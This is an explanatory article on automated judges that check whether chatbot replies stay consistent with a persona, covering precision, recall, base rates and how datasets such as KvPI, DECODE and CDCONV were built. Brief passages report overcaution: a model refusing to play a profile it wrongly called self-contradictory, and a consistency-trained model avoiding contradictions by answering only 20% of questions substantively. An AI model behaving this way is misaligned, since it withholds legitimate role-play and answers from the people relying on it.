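# Automated judges of persona consistency in dialogue: precision, recall and the base-rate problem

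## Personas, judges and the four outcomes of a verdict

A persona, or profile, is a set of stated facts or traits that a speaker in a dialogue has to keep to. The speaker is usually a program, such as a chatbot with a name and a home town, a character in a role-play, or a simulated patient on whom trainee counsellors practise. A developer writes the persona and gives it, along with the conversation so far, to a large language model (the kind of text-generating program behind most current chatbots). Each reply is supposed to fit the persona, but some don't. Because a single experiment can produce tens of thousands of replies, developers often use a second program, the judge, to label each reply consistent or inconsistent with the persona.

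Many personas consist of short sentences. In *Personalizing Dialogue Agents*, Zhang, Dinan and colleagues (2018) asked online workers to invent characters in about five sentences each. The single example they showed the workers opens with "I am a vegetarian. I like swimming." and also mentions a father who used to work for Ford, a favourite band and a new job in advertising design. Pairs of workers then chatted in character, and their 10,907 dialogues became PersonaChat, the source of the best-known test data for judges.

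Other personas are lists of attributes and values. Song, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Profile Consistency Identification for Open-domain Dialogue Agents*, collected profiles from Weibo, a Chinese social network, in the form *gender: female, location: Beijing, constellation: Leo* (constellation means star sign). They also show why matching words is not enough to check a reply. Suppose a speaker's profile gives her location as Beijing, and someone tells her he is going there tomorrow. "I am glad you could come to Beijing" fits the profile. "I also hope to visit Beijing one day" mentions the same city but conflicts with the profile, since it implies she has never been there. An offer to show him around Tsinghua University fits the profile without mentioning Beijing.

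A reply is inconsistent if it conflicts with the persona. The conflict need not be about a fact, because some personas include character traits, such as high agreeableness. Li, Wei and colleagues (2026) point out in *Do LLMs Understand Personality?* that a reply can get every fact about a character right and still be out of character.

### Why developers check replies

Zhang and colleagues gave chatbots a persona because chatbots at the time learned from dialogues by many different speakers and had no stable personality. Welleck, Weston and colleagues (2018), in *Dialogue Natural Language Inference*, cite one that answered a question about its job with "i'm a lawyer" and the next such question with "i'm a doctor". A persona helped, but Welleck and colleagues found that chatbots with one still contradicted it. They add that such contradictions are jarring even when they are relatively rare.

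A contradiction does more harm when someone is learning from the replies. Rudolph, Engert and Albrecht (2026), in *Evaluating Role-Consistency in LLMs for Counselor Training*, study a virtual client for students of online counselling, who seldom meet real clients and otherwise need a partner and a supervisor for every role-play. One of its seven personas, Lina, gave up cannabis a week ago after smoking around seven joints a day, but her husband still smokes it. A student who practises on Lina gains little if she forgets about her husband. Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Consistently Simulating Human Personas with Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning*, describe simulated patients with depression who turn cheerful after a few exchanges, as if cured. Leins, Haase and colleagues (2026), in *Prompting Against Persona Drift*, note that the results of a usability test become meaningless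 if a simulated student who is meant to be a beginner starts to answer like an expert.

In *Persistent Personas?*, Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues (2025) ran dialogues of more than 100 rounds with seven models. The models kept to their personas less as the dialogues went on, especially when the user wanted tasks done instead of asking the character about itself. Leins and colleagues tested five ways of correcting such drift in 1,200 conversations with four models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5. The most effective method cut the rate of drift by 87%, though this figure depends on the accuracy of the model judges that rated the drift. No method eliminated drift, so a developer who uses the most effective one will have fewer slips but will still need to check for them.

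### What a judge takes in and gives out

A judge needs the persona, the reply and usually the dialogue so far, since a reply such as "Yes, two of them" is unclear without the question. Some judges are classifiers trained for the task. Welleck and colleagues trained one that compares a single utterance with a single persona sentence and assigns one of three labels, including contradiction. Other judges are general-purpose language models that follow a written instruction.

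The judge used by Abdulhai and colleagues, Meta's open model Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, belongs to the second group. Its prompt contains a sentence about the scenario, the speaker's persona and one line of dialogue, without the surrounding conversation. The judge must write a sentence of reasoning about the intention behind the line, then answer YES if the line contradicts the persona or NO if it fits. One persona is Ethan Thompson, 27, who grew up in small-town Wisconsin and works as a sustainability coordinator at a brewery. In the dialogue, Ethan says he is originally from the Pacific Northwest and works for a search-and-rescue non-profit. The judge answered YES. A verdict of "inconsistent" like this one is called a flag. The judge flagged two of Ethan's five lines, so the dialogue's consistency score was 3/5, or 0.6.

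Many judges return a grade instead. In *Memory-Driven Role-Playing* (2026), GPT-4.1-mini receives a persona file, the dialogue and the response, and returns a score from 1 to 10. The judge in *PHASE-Tree* (2026) grades from 1 to 5, with instructions to use only the supplied profile text and ignore what it already knows about a famous character. Turning a grade into a verdict requires a cut-off. Abdulhai and colleagues counted 3 or below as inconsistent on the six-point scale their human raters used.

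Leins and colleagues do not show their judges the persona. Their simulated students have ADHD, and four judges rate 18 symptoms in each stretch of four turns, so that the researchers can track how strongly the symptoms show during the conversation. This works for a persona that a clinical questionnaire can measure, but it would not detect Ethan's move to the Pacific Northwest.

The main reason to use a program instead of human raters is the volume of material. Abdulhai and colleagues had about 39,000 lines of dialogue to score, and the judges used by Leins and colleagues produced 604,800 ratings. Song and colleagues used three human annotators per item, and the annotation took nearly four months. The experts in *Voice-Enabled Virtual Patients for Interactive Training in Standardized Clinical Assessment* rated only 20 interviews with a simulated patient. All 20 ratings of consistency with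 the profile were favourable. This is encouraging but limited evidence, because if one interview in fifty contained a contradiction, a random sample of 20 would contain none about two times in three.

Price and speed also matter, though the clearest figures come from related tasks. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026) reports that hate speech labels cost 8.3 cents each from people and about a tenth of a cent each from GPT-5.2. In *Automating Evaluation of AI Text Generation in Healthcare*, a model judge took 22 seconds on average to assess a clinical summary, while human evaluators took 600.

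Researchers still test a judge against people, by comparing its verdicts with a gold set, a collection of replies with trusted human labels. Luz de Araujo and colleagues checked their judge against 250 ratings by one of the paper's authors. Human labels should be treated with some caution, however, because raters can disagree. When Abdulhai and colleagues had several people rate the same dialogue snippets, pairs of raters agreed only 72.91% of the time. An explicit persona may help, because it gives raters something definite to check a reply against. In *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution* (2026), three annotators agreed only weakly about style, where they had no such reference point.

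### The four outcomes

A judge's verdict on a reply has four possible outcomes when compared with a trusted label. The judge can flag an inconsistent reply (a true flag) or pass it (a miss). It can also flag a consistent reply (a false alarm) or pass it (a correct pass).

Ethan's dialogue illustrates these outcomes. The flag on the Pacific Northwest line is a true flag, since the persona places his childhood in Wisconsin. Later he mentions that he has worked with the non-profit for over five years, and the judge passed the line as a good fit for an environmentalist. This is arguably a miss, because in context the non-profit is the search-and-rescue group, and in the persona he works at a brewery. But the judge was given only the line itself, which doesn't identify the non-profit. His other flagged line, about rescuing a hiker from a cliff, is harder to classify. The judge flagged it because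 the persona mentions no background in rescue or climbing, and whether that omission counts as a conflict depends on the rule the human labellers follow.

In a hypothetical example of the four outcomes, a judge reviews 1,000 replies, half of them inconsistent. It flags 60% of the inconsistent replies and passes 95% of the consistent ones.

| | Judge flags | Judge passes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
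| **Inconsistent reply** | 300 true flags | 200 misses | 500 |
| **Consistent reply** | 25 false alarms | 475 correct passes | 500 |
| **Total** | 325 | 675 | 1,000 |

All the usual measures are ratios of numbers in this table.

| Measure | Definition | Value for this judge |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate (prevalence) | share of all replies that are inconsistent | 500 / 1,000 = 0.50 |
| Recall (sensitivity, true-positive rate) | share of inconsistent replies that the judge flags | 300 / 500 = 0.60 |
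| Specificity | share of consistent replies that the judge passes | 475 / 500 = 0.95 |
| False-alarm rate | share of consistent replies that the judge flags | 25 / 500 = 0.05 |
| Precision | share of flagged replies that are inconsistent | 300 / 325 ≈ 0.92 |
| Accuracy | share of all verdicts that are right | 775 / 1,000 = 0.775 |

The base rate depends on the set of replies, not on the judge. The false-alarm rate is one minus the specificity, so readers can calculate either from the other.

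Recall and precision are easy to confuse because both count the 300 true flags. Recall is their share of the 500 inconsistent replies, and precision is their share of all 325 flags. A developer who wants to know how many contradictions the judge misses needs recall. This judge misses two in five. Someone who has to read the flagged replies will care more about precision, which is high here, with 12 in every 13 flags correct. The 25 mistaken flags are nearly 8% of all flags, but the false-alarm rate is 5% because it divides them by the 500 consistent replies.

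No single row of the second table is enough to describe a judge. A judge that never flags anything has a specificity of 1 but a recall of 0. Its accuracy on these replies would be 0.50, and its precision would be undefined, because there would be no flags to divide by. Accuracy also doesn't show which kind of mistake a judge makes. The invented judge's accuracy of 0.775 reflects its 225 wrong verdicts, but not the fact that 200 of them are misses.

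### Which class is "positive"

Recall and precision are measured for one of the two classes, called the "positive" class. Here the positive class is the inconsistent reply, just as a medical test is positive when it detects the disease. Many papers do the reverse. Li and colleagues call the persona-consistent response positive. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), which covers judges in general, in effect does the same. It defines sensitivity as the probability that a judge accepts a correct response, and specificity as the probability that it rejects an incorrect one. Abdulhai and colleagues mix the two conventions, since their judge answers YES to a contradiction while their score counts a consistent line as 1.

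With "consistent" as the positive class instead, the invented judge has a recall of 0.95, a specificity of 0.60 and a precision of 475 / 675, or about 0.70. Only its accuracy is unchanged, at 0.775. A reader who overlooked which class was positive would think the judge catches 95% of contradictions, when it catches 60%.

The even split between consistent and inconsistent replies is also a choice. It is common in test sets, and one of the three that Li and colleagues built has it. Nobody sets the balance in a working chatbot, where contradictions may be far less common. What can a developer conclude from a recall of 0.60, a specificity of 0.95 and an accuracy of 0.775 when only one or two replies in a hundred are inconsistent?

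## Which replies count as inconsistent, and how often they occur

Before answering, the developer needs to know how a figure like one or two in a hundred was produced. Someone has to decide which replies conflict with the persona and then count them, and the decision can affect the figure more than the counting does. One Chinese dataset has a base rate of 26%, 48% or 72%, depending on how its users group the labels.

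### From three labels to two

Song and colleagues' KvPI (Key-value Profile Identification) dataset contains profiles and replies from Weibo. Each item consists of a profile, a post and the profile owner's reply, which annotators labelled *entailed*, *contradicted* or *irrelevant*. An entailed reply reveals something about the speaker that agrees with the profile, while a contradicted reply reveals something about the speaker that conflicts with at least one entry. An irrelevant reply touches on the subject of an entry, such as places, but reveals nothing about the speaker.

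If a speaker's profile lists Beijing as their location, the replies "I also hope to visit Beijing one day" and "I am in Seattle" both count as contradicted. "She lives in Seattle" is irrelevant because it is about someone else, and "I'm interested in the history of Beijing" is irrelevant because anyone could say it.

The label also depends on how specific the profile is, because a more detailed profile gives the speaker more to contradict. One man's profile in KvPI gives his location as Xi'an, in Shaanxi province, but he writes that "we are in Hancheng", another city in the same province. The annotators labelled this contradicted. If his profile had listed only "Shaanxi", the same reply would have fitted, just as a reply that places the speaker in Suzhou fits a profile that lists only "Jiangsu", Suzhou's province.

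KvPI has 118,540 items, of which 33,114 are entailed, 31,000 contradicted and 54,426 irrelevant. A judge that either flags or passes a reply has no third class, so the irrelevant replies must be counted as either consistent or inconsistent.

| What to do with irrelevant replies | Inconsistent replies | All replies | Base rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count them as consistent | 31,000 | 118,540 | 26% |
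| Leave them out | 31,000 | 64,114 | 48% |
| Count them as inconsistent | 85,426 | 118,540 | 72% |

Under the rule in the first row, a reply is inconsistent only if it conflicts with the persona. The rule in the last row is suited to testing whether a reply expresses the persona, and it makes "She lives in Seattle" an error. Leaving out irrelevant replies makes the task look simpler, but a working chatbot will still produce them, and the judge will have to deal with them. When a paper reports results for only two classes, readers should check how the irrelevant replies were handled.

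### Changes of mind, jokes and silence

Lina, the simulated counselling client whose persona says she gave up cannabis a week ago, might admit during a session that she smoked again last night. A strict reader would flag the reply as inconsistent, though a counsellor would call it a relapse. It is a conflict only if the persona is meant to describe Lina throughout the conversation and not just at the start, which the developer has to decide in advance. Similarly, Song and colleagues suggest that some of the Weibo users who contradicted their profiles had forgotten to update them, in which case their replies were true.

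Wang, Zhu and Ning (2026), in *Towards Proactive Detection of User-Side Implicit Conflicts in Human–LLM Dialogue*, give changes of mind their own label. Their dataset, UC-Bench, is about users whose requests to a chatbot conflict with each other. If a user writes "change it to" and replaces an earlier requirement, that is an *explicit revision*. If a user asks for a trip with his wife and kids and later adds a wine-pairing dinner and a late-night jazz show without comment, that is an *implicit conflict*. A persona judge could likewise pass a change that the speaker announces, such as Lina's relapse, and flag one that goes unmentioned.

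Jokes can look like contradictions when they aren't. One woman in KvPI answers a warning that girls catch cold easily with "I'm not a girl! I am a middle-aged woman!" Her profile gives her gender as female and the reply is labelled entailed, but a judge that matched words might call it a contradiction because of "not a girl". *Mind2Dialogue* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) had language models play users with given profiles, and it instructed a judge not to count several similar cases as contradictions. These are hypotheticals such as "imagine I were a chef", role-play in a story that the user has requested, remarks about a friend who is a chef, and opinions. The instructions don't mention jokes, but the same reasoning applies, since a joking speaker doesn't assert the literal fact. The judge can also answer "unclear" when the wording is ambiguous, so the researchers have another middle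 label and must decide how to count it.

Some persona traits never show up in the replies. If a persona includes a love of dogs and the reply is about the weather, there is no conflict. A trait like high agreeableness is harder to judge, because a character who shows no warmth in fifty replies has arguably failed to keep to the persona, even though no single reply conflicts with it. But if missing traits count as errors, a chatbot can earn a higher score by mentioning its traits when they aren't relevant. In one experiment in *Controlling and Assessing Appropriate Persona Use in LLM-based Dialogue Generation* (2026), Llama 3.1 wrote replies for PersonaChat dialogues with varying amounts of persona information. Its consistency score was 0.42 with no persona and 0.98 with the full persona, but a measure of persona overuse also rose, from 0.74 to 0.89.

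### Impossible or merely unlikely

Some researchers count only direct contradictions as inconsistent. In *SimInter* (2026), a system that simulates users of a film recommender, Claude Haiku 4.5 checks each simulated user's statements against an earlier conversation. It is instructed to flag directly opposing statements, but not rephrasing, elaboration or unrelated remarks. Abdulhai and colleagues similarly ask their judge to look for a "CLEAR" conflict between a line and earlier ones.

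*PICon* (Kim, Im and colleagues, 2026) counts only conflicts in what a speaker asserts, such as age, occupation or place of residence. It excludes speaking style, preferences, values and personality, because real people combine traits that seem to clash, as when an extrovert prefers to stay at home. *SimInter* also defines inconsistency narrowly, but it does count some preferences. A simulated user who praises a film from the profile's list of dislikes triggers a high-severity error.

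*From Memory to Behavior* (2026), which simulates social media influencers, has a much broader list of errors. Besides contradictions of the persona's history, it includes vocabulary the persona wouldn't use, sentences of the wrong length or rhythm, and an inner state that doesn't match the persona's usual reactions. The broader list makes sense, because an influencer known for short, chatty sentences who starts writing long, formal ones is out of character even if every fact is right. It also raises the base rate, because a reply can be inconsistent in many more ways.

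Using "unlikely" as a standard requires someone to judge what is likely, and language models can be bad at this. *The Chameleon's Limit* (2026) describes a model that refused to play an accountant with no education, high neuroticism and low agreeableness, saying the profile contradicted itself. The researchers had deliberately kept such profiles because neurotic, disagreeable accountants exist. *Faithful Persona Steering under Incongruity via Dual-Stream Refinement* (2026) reports that when a persona supports military spending but is socially liberal, the model often plays a single consistent type instead, possibly because its training penalised contradiction too heavily. A judge with the same tendency would mark faithful portrayals of such a person as inconsistent.

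Factual contradictions, such as a wrong home town, and lapses in style, such as an odd turn of phrase, may both matter to a developer. They are better counted separately because they differ in how often they occur and in how well raters agree about them, which makes a single combined rate hard to interpret.

### One sentence, one reply or one conversation

The base rate also depends on how much text receives a single label. If each sentence a chatbot writes has a 1% chance of conflicting with the persona, independently of the others, a five-sentence reply has a chance of 1 − 0.99⁵, or about 4.9%, of containing at least one conflict. Labeling whole replies instead of single sentences would therefore make the base rate nearly five times as high for the same chatbot.

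Judging a chatbot's sentences in isolation can also hide conflicts or suggest false ones. Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2022), in *CDCONV*, a Chinese dataset of chatbot contradictions, give the example of a chatbot that answers "Dogs, cats" and later says it dislikes cats. A reader can see the conflict only by knowing that the first question was which animals it likes. Conversely, a chatbot that says it loves rice and then answers "I dislike!" may seem to contradict itself unless the reader knows that the second question was about noodles. Zheng and colleagues' classifier judged about 75.7% of conversations correctly when given only the chatbot's two utterances, and 78.6% when also given the users' questions. A version that checked for each type of contradiction in turn reached 80.4%.

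Some contradictions appear only when more than two statements are considered together. Kim and colleagues describe a speaker who names a spouse, later says that the person with that name died in 2004, and then gives a wedding date in 2018. Any two of these statements are compatible, but all three together are not. An automated judge or human annotator that compares a reply with one earlier statement at a time cannot find this contradiction, so the measured base rate leaves out such cases.

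### How Song and colleagues built KvPI

KvPI shows how far a dataset's base rate can differ from that of its raw material. Song and colleagues started with about 30 million items from Weibo, each with a profile, a post and a reply. Most replies had nothing to do with the three profile attributes (gender, location and star sign), so the researchers used a classifier and hand-written rules to select about 150,000 candidates. Annotators removed about 10,000 of these as unrelated to the profile and labelled the remaining 140,000. Two annotators then checked each label, and the researchers discarded the items with low agreement, which left 118,540.

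Song and colleagues also wanted roughly balanced classes but didn't have enough contradictions. About two-thirds of the 31,000 items came from genuine pairs of profile and reply. For the rest, they took entailed replies and changed each profile just enough to contradict the reply. Annotators checked these items like any others.

The roughly 20,000 genuine contradictions are about 0.07% of the original 30 million items. The true share must be somewhat higher, since the filter and the later checks will have removed some contradictions. The figure also covers only three attributes in replies written by people. Still, almost all of the difference between 0.07% and 26% comes from decisions about which items to keep.

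To test the labels, Song and colleagues gave 2,000 random items from the finished dataset to two new annotators. Their kappa, a measure of agreement corrected for chance, was 0.857, where 1 is perfect agreement. This is high, but the researchers had already removed the items that annotators disagreed about, so it reflects how clear the remaining cases are more than how well people agree on Weibo replies in general.

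Song and colleagues then trained a judge, KvBERT, on 96,540 of the items. BERT, a pre-trained language model, processes the profile and the reply as one sequence of words. A second network encodes the grammatical structure of the reply and the structure of the profile, in which "Beijing" belongs to "location" and "Leo" to "constellation". A final layer combines the two outputs and assigns one of the three labels. KvBERT labelled 91.7% of 11,000 test items correctly, compared with 88.6% for the best rival model and 61.3% for a simple classifier that used only single words and pairs of neighbouring words. When versions of KvBERT were trained on one attribute at a time, accuracy was lowest for gender, at 85.9%, compared with 94.5% for star signs.

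Song and colleagues also used their judge, KvBERT, to choose replies, because accuracy on the test set doesn't show whether it is useful. For each of 300 prompts, 100 per attribute, a search program retrieved 20 replies from a collection of Weibo dialogues. KvBERT then reranked them, putting entailed replies first, irrelevant ones next and contradicted ones last. Human annotators labelled the top replies before and after reranking.

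| Attribute | Contradicted, before → after | Entailed, before → after | Irrelevant, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 9% → 9% | 56% → 57% | 35% → 34% |
| Star sign | 20% → 6% | 22% → 30% | 58% → 64% |
| Location | 33% → 11% | 10% → 11% | 57% → 78% |

Reranking cut contradictions by two-thirds or more for star signs and locations but left the rate for gender unchanged. For location, nearly all of the improvement came from replies that reveal nothing about where the speaker is. Among the other replies, the share of contradictions fell only from 77% to 50%. Each attribute was tested with 100 prompts, so small differences mean little.

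These rates are also far higher than a user would see in ordinary conversation. Song and colleagues chose prompts that would draw out the attribute in question, and the search program gave the profile a weight of only 15% when it retrieved replies. Most of those replies came from people with other profiles, so many named the wrong place.

### Contradictions in ordinary conversations

Zheng and colleagues read 200 conversations between people and two Chinese chatbots, EVA and PLATO, to find out how often chatbots contradict themselves when nobody is trying to make them. The conversations averaged about 30 turns and roughly one contradiction, so about 3% of the chatbots' replies were contradictory. Even at this low rate, about 64% of the conversations would contain at least one contradiction if the contradictions were spread at random.

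Only 54% of the contradictions conflicted with something said earlier, which amounts to just under 2% of replies. In another 18% the chatbot spoke as if it were the user, and in 16% it contradicted itself within a single reply, such as by answering "No, I only have a daughter" when asked whether it had children. Most of the rest were errors about the time or about facts in the world. The conflicts did not have to involve a written persona, but in the dataset that Zheng and colleagues later built, about 98% of the conflicts with earlier dialogue concerned the chatbot's attributes, opinions or experiences, which are the things a persona describes.

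Sato, Akama and colleagues (2024), in *A Large Collection of Model-generated Contradictory Responses for Consistency-aware Dialogue Systems*, show how much the measured rate of contradictions depends on who judges the replies. They took 100 random dialogue excerpts that ended in a question and had seven chatbots answer each one. Ten workers then judged whether each of the 700 answers contradicted the speaker's previous statement. At least one worker saw a contradiction in 27.7% of the answers, at least two in 9.6%, at least three in 4.7% and at least four in 1.6%.

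The answers and workers stay the same, and only the number of votes required changes. If one vote in ten is enough, that vote may be a mistake, but requiring four votes will miss contradictions that take some care to notice. No threshold is obviously correct, so a base rate of 2% or 10% is hard to interpret without knowing the voting rule.

Newer models contradict themselves less often than these older chatbots. In the main experiment by Sato and colleagues, ChatGPT contradicted itself in 113 of 3,798 labelled answers (3%), compared with 58% for BlenderBot 2.

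Both figures come from questions and answers that Sato and colleagues selected as likely to produce contradictions, so the rates in normal use would be lower.

Studies from 2025 and 2026 report different rates, partly because they count different things. *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)* (2025) counts replies in which a model refuses to answer or speaks as an AI assistant instead of the person it is playing. Three open models did so in at most 2.4% of cases, though Gemma-3-27b's rate was higher. The figure for the *Mind2Dialogue* corpus is for whole simulated conversations. After automatic checks had removed the worst ones, human reviewers found that 24 conversations, or 1.94% of those they checked, violated the persona.

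Kim and colleagues put much more pressure on their speakers, asking 63 people and eight groups of persona-playing programs 50 questions each, most of them based on earlier answers in order to expose contradictions. The people contradicted themselves in 6% of their answers. The groups of programs averaged from 2% to 46%, and the five that used Gemini 3 Flash averaged from 2% to 12%. A language model counted the contradictions, so these figures include its false alarms, which may account for some of the 6% for people. A low rate can also be a sign of evasion. The model that Abdulhai and colleagues had trained for consistency contradicted itself in only 4% of its answers, but it gave a substantive answer to just 20% of the questions.

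A base rate of one or two inconsistent replies in a hundred is therefore plausible for a good model in ordinary conversation. But none of these studies had human raters count the replies that conflicted with a written persona in conversations that nobody had steered.

### Why a constructed test set fixes its own base rate

If one reply in 30 contains a contradiction, finding 4,351 contradictions would mean reading about 130,000 replies. Zheng and colleagues provoked them instead. They asked a chatbot a question, recorded its answer and then automatically generated a second message of a kind that tends to cause contradictions. Some of these messages were short and empty, like "Emm". Others repeated the first question in different words, replaced a word with its opposite or asked about something already said. The most effective kind asked whether the chatbot knew something the user had just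 told it, which led the chatbot EVA to contradict the earlier dialogue 62% of the time. After human screening, the dataset had 11,660 conversations, of which 4,351 (37%) contained a contradiction. Zheng and colleagues call the conversations with contradictions "negative" samples, reversing the convention that an inconsistent reply is positive.

Sato and colleagues collected 4,350 dialogue excerpts ending in follow-up questions, which ask for more detail about something the other speaker has said. They identified these questions by measuring how much less probable a language model found each one when they removed the earlier statement. Eight chatbots then responded to the excerpts. For each response, the researchers generated 100 candidates and kept one that an existing detector rated as likely to be contradictory. Three workers judged each response. The researchers labelled it contradictory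 if at least two workers saw a contradiction and consistent if none did, and they excluded responses where only one did. This left 10,503 contradictory and 17,271 consistent responses, a base rate of 38% for contradictions.

The similarity between 37% and 38% is a coincidence. Each figure depends on how hard the researchers pushed the chatbots and which replies they kept, so different trigger questions would have produced a different figure. For UC-Bench, Wang and colleagues set the ratio directly. Their annotators could not reliably identify any implicit conflicts in 152 real conversations selected as especially suitable for studying them, so the annotators wrote conflicting messages themselves. The researchers fixed the first part of the dataset at 60 implicit conflicts, 20 explicit revisions and 20 normal messages, which gave implicit conflicts a base rate of 60%.

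It is reasonable to test a judge on a set with extra contradictions, because a random sample of 1,000 replies might contain only 10 or 20, too few to measure recall precisely. But the share of contradictions in such a set is not an estimate of how often chatbots contradict themselves.

### Why manufactured contradictions may be easier to spot

How researchers obtain contradictions also affects how hard they are to recognise. A person who sets out to write a contradictory reply usually makes the conflict plain. Sato and colleagues compared their collection of chatbot replies with DECODE, a dataset of contradictions written by people. When at least one of three workers saw a contradiction, the other two agreed for 78.4% of the human-written replies but only 30.4% of the chatbot replies. One chatbot, asked how a promising interview had gone, said it had gone well because "they called me back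 to set up an interview". Whether that is a contradiction depends on whether "an interview" means a second one.

Chatbots also contradict themselves within a single reply, which people rarely do when they write contradictory replies. One chatbot said that it had been to a place before and that the place was in a country it had never visited. In samples of 50 contradictory replies from each of eight chatbots, Sato and colleagues found such conflicts in 8% to 24% of replies for seven of the chatbots and in none for ChatGPT. There were also none in 200 human-written contradictions.

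A detector trained on part of DECODE classified 95.2% of human-written test cases correctly, but its accuracy on the chatbots' replies was between 54% and 65.5%, on test sets where guessing would give 50%. This comparison exaggerates the gap because Sato and colleagues had picked those replies with the help of a detector trained on DECODE, so even the consistent ones tended to be the kind that such a detector labels contradictory. A fairer test uses replies from an older set of conversations between people and chatbots, which they had not selected in this way. On those replies, the same detector scored 74.9%, and a version trained on all of DECODE scored 82.9%, compared with 95.8% on human-written cases. The detectors were therefore 13 to 20 percentage points less accurate on chatbots' replies than on human-written cases.

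The rewritten profiles in KvPI may have a similar effect. Only profiles with entailed replies were rewritten, and those replies reveal the speaker's attribute clearly enough for annotators to match it to the profile. Changing the profile then produces an equally clear conflict.

Manufactured conflicts are not always easy to detect, though. UC-Bench's annotators tried to write conflicts that a reader has to infer, and 16 recent models found on average only 25% of them in the first part of the dataset. The best model, Kimi K2.6, found 53%. How well a test predicts a judge's recall in use depends on how closely the test cases resemble the mistakes that the chatbot really makes. If the invented judge's recall of 0.60 had been measured on blunt, human-written contradictions, the judge would probably miss more than 40% of a chatbot's own.

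## How judges reach a verdict

A judge's design partly determines how many contradictions it misses and how many false alarms it raises. Older judges are trained classifiers, while most newer ones are prompted language models. *Back in Style* (2026), a study of simulated customers, reports that prompted models remain the main way to check whether a simulated user fits its persona. Some recent designs split the verdict into several narrower questions because a single overall judgement can hide an error.

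### Comparing a reply with one persona sentence

In natural language inference (NLI), a classifier labels a pair of sentences *entailment* if the first implies the second, *contradiction* if they conflict and *neutral* otherwise. Welleck and colleagues applied NLI to personas by assuming that any conflict lies between the reply and a single persona sentence. Their judge compares the reply with each persona sentence in turn and treats the reply as conflicting with the persona if it labels any pair a contradiction.

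Dialogue NLI, the dataset used to train the classifier, contains about 343,000 sentence pairs from PersonaChat. Workers summarised each of the 10,832 persona sentences as a triple of subject, relation and object, rather than labelling the training pairs one by one. For example, "I have a pet dog" became *(i, have_pet, dog)*. A program then gave the same triple to a line of chat if the speaker had that sentence in their persona and the line either contained the object ("dog") or used words very similar to those in the sentence.

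The label of each pair follows from its triples. Two sentences with the same triple are an entailment, and three kinds of swap produce contradictions:

- A relation swap pairs sentences with the same object but opposite relations, such as liking cooking and disliking it.
- An entity swap keeps the relation and changes the object, so that a short speaker becomes tall.
- A number swap changes a quantity, so that "i have a brother and 3 sisters" conflicts with a sentence about four sisters.

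Neutral pairs include greetings, two different facts from one persona, and unrelated facts such as owning a car and owning a pet.

Welleck and colleagues had three workers label each of the 16,500 test pairs, and kept a pair in a gold set if at least two of them agreed with the automatic label. Only 75% of the pairs met this standard. The workers confirmed 88% of the number swaps but only 67% of the entity swaps. One likely reason for the lower figure is that the rules count any change of object as a conflict for some relations. Previous profession is one of these relations, although someone may have been both a waiter and a teacher.

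The best classifier, ESIM, computes an attention score between each word in one sentence and each word in the other. The other classifier, InferSent, encodes each sentence separately before comparing them.

| Classifier | Accuracy, full test set | Accuracy, gold set |
|---|---|---|
| ESIM | 88.2% | 92.45% |
| InferSent | 85.7% | 90.0% |
| InferSent, shown only one of the two sentences | 57.2% | 51.5% |
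| InferSent, trained on general NLI data | 46.4% | 47.0% |
| Always the most common label | 34.5% | 35.0% |

ESIM's two figures imply that it reproduced the automatic label for about 75% of the pairs missing from the gold set, even though at least two of the three workers had rejected that label. This means ESIM had also learned the errors in the labelling rules.

A judge trained on general NLI data, which consisted of sentences about images, did poorly on people's casual talk about themselves. A classifier that saw only one sentence of each pair had nothing to compare it with, yet it scored well above what always guessing the most common label would achieve. The wording of a single sentence therefore helps predict the label, and a judge can learn such clues without learning to detect conflicts. Another version of ESIM received the triples instead of the sentences and scored over 99%. This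 is unsurprising, since the labels were derived from the triples, but it suggests that the hard part is extracting the fact from a sentence like "height is missing from my stature".

Welleck and colleagues also used ESIM to choose a chatbot's replies. When ESIM flagged a candidate reply as contradicting the persona, they lowered the reply's score in proportion to ESIM's confidence. A top-ranked reply flagged with full confidence fell to about tenth place. They tested this on prompts with 31 candidate replies each, ten of them contradictory. For prompts about what the speaker has, the share with a contradiction ranked first fell from 32.5% to 8.96%. It fell from 17.6% to 4.1% for likes and from 8.0% to 5.7% for attributes.

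These tests favoured the judge because the same triples that produced its training labels also determined which candidates were contradictory. The improvement was smaller when people held 100 conversations with each version of the chatbot. They marked 23% of the chatbot's lines as contradictory without reranking and 19% with it. After a statistical correction for how strict each person was, the figures were 25% and 16%.

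### Comparing a reply with the conversation

A chatbot can also contradict a detail that it made up earlier and that isn't in its persona. Nie, Williamson and colleagues built the DECODE dataset to train judges for such cases (*I like fish, especially dolphins*, 2020). Workers continued existing dialogues so that the last message contradicted an earlier one, producing 17,713 contradictory dialogues. For testing, the researchers used only contradictory dialogues that three other workers had all confirmed, and added an equal number of consistent ones.

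Researchers compared two versions of a classifier based on RoBERTa, a pre-trained language model similar to BERT. One version processed the entire earlier dialogue as a single text. The other paired the last message with each earlier line by the same speaker, estimated the probability of a contradiction for each pair, and used the highest.

| Test cases | Whole dialogue at once | Line by line |
|---|---|---|
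| Contradictions written by people | 96.9% | 93.2% |
| Real chats between people and chatbots | 70.0% | 84.7% |
| Human-written cases with the contradicted lines removed | 34.4% | 78.4% |

The whole-dialogue judge was more accurate on human-written cases but fell far behind on chatbots' replies. The last row suggests why. Its cases are all consistent because they leave out the earlier remark that the speaker would be contradicting. In one, a speaker says that Brussels sprouts and liver sound delicious, and the dialogue omits an earlier remark calling them disgusting. Because every case in the row is consistent, accuracy here equals specificity, and the whole-dialogue judge wrongly flagged nearly two-thirds of them. It had apparently learned to recognize how people write when asked to contradict themselves.

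The line-by-line judge ignores the other speaker, so it would struggle with the chatbot that loves rice and answers "I dislike!" to a question about noodles. It also performed worse on the raw conversations from which Nie and colleagues drew their balanced chatbot test. There it caught 74% of the contradictions, but only 24% of its flags were correct. Contradictions made up about 4% of the lines in those conversations, compared with half of the cases in the balanced test.

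Nie and colleagues then used the line-by-line judge to choose among 40 candidate replies from the chatbot BlenderBot. The share of replies that the judge flagged as contradictory fell from 29.0% to 1.1%, but the share that human raters flagged fell only from 31.8% to 25.6%. Selection had removed nearly all the replies that the judge flags, so the remaining contradictions were mostly ones that it misses. A developer who uses a judge to select replies therefore needs a different judge, or human raters, to measure the result.

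### How false alarms accumulate

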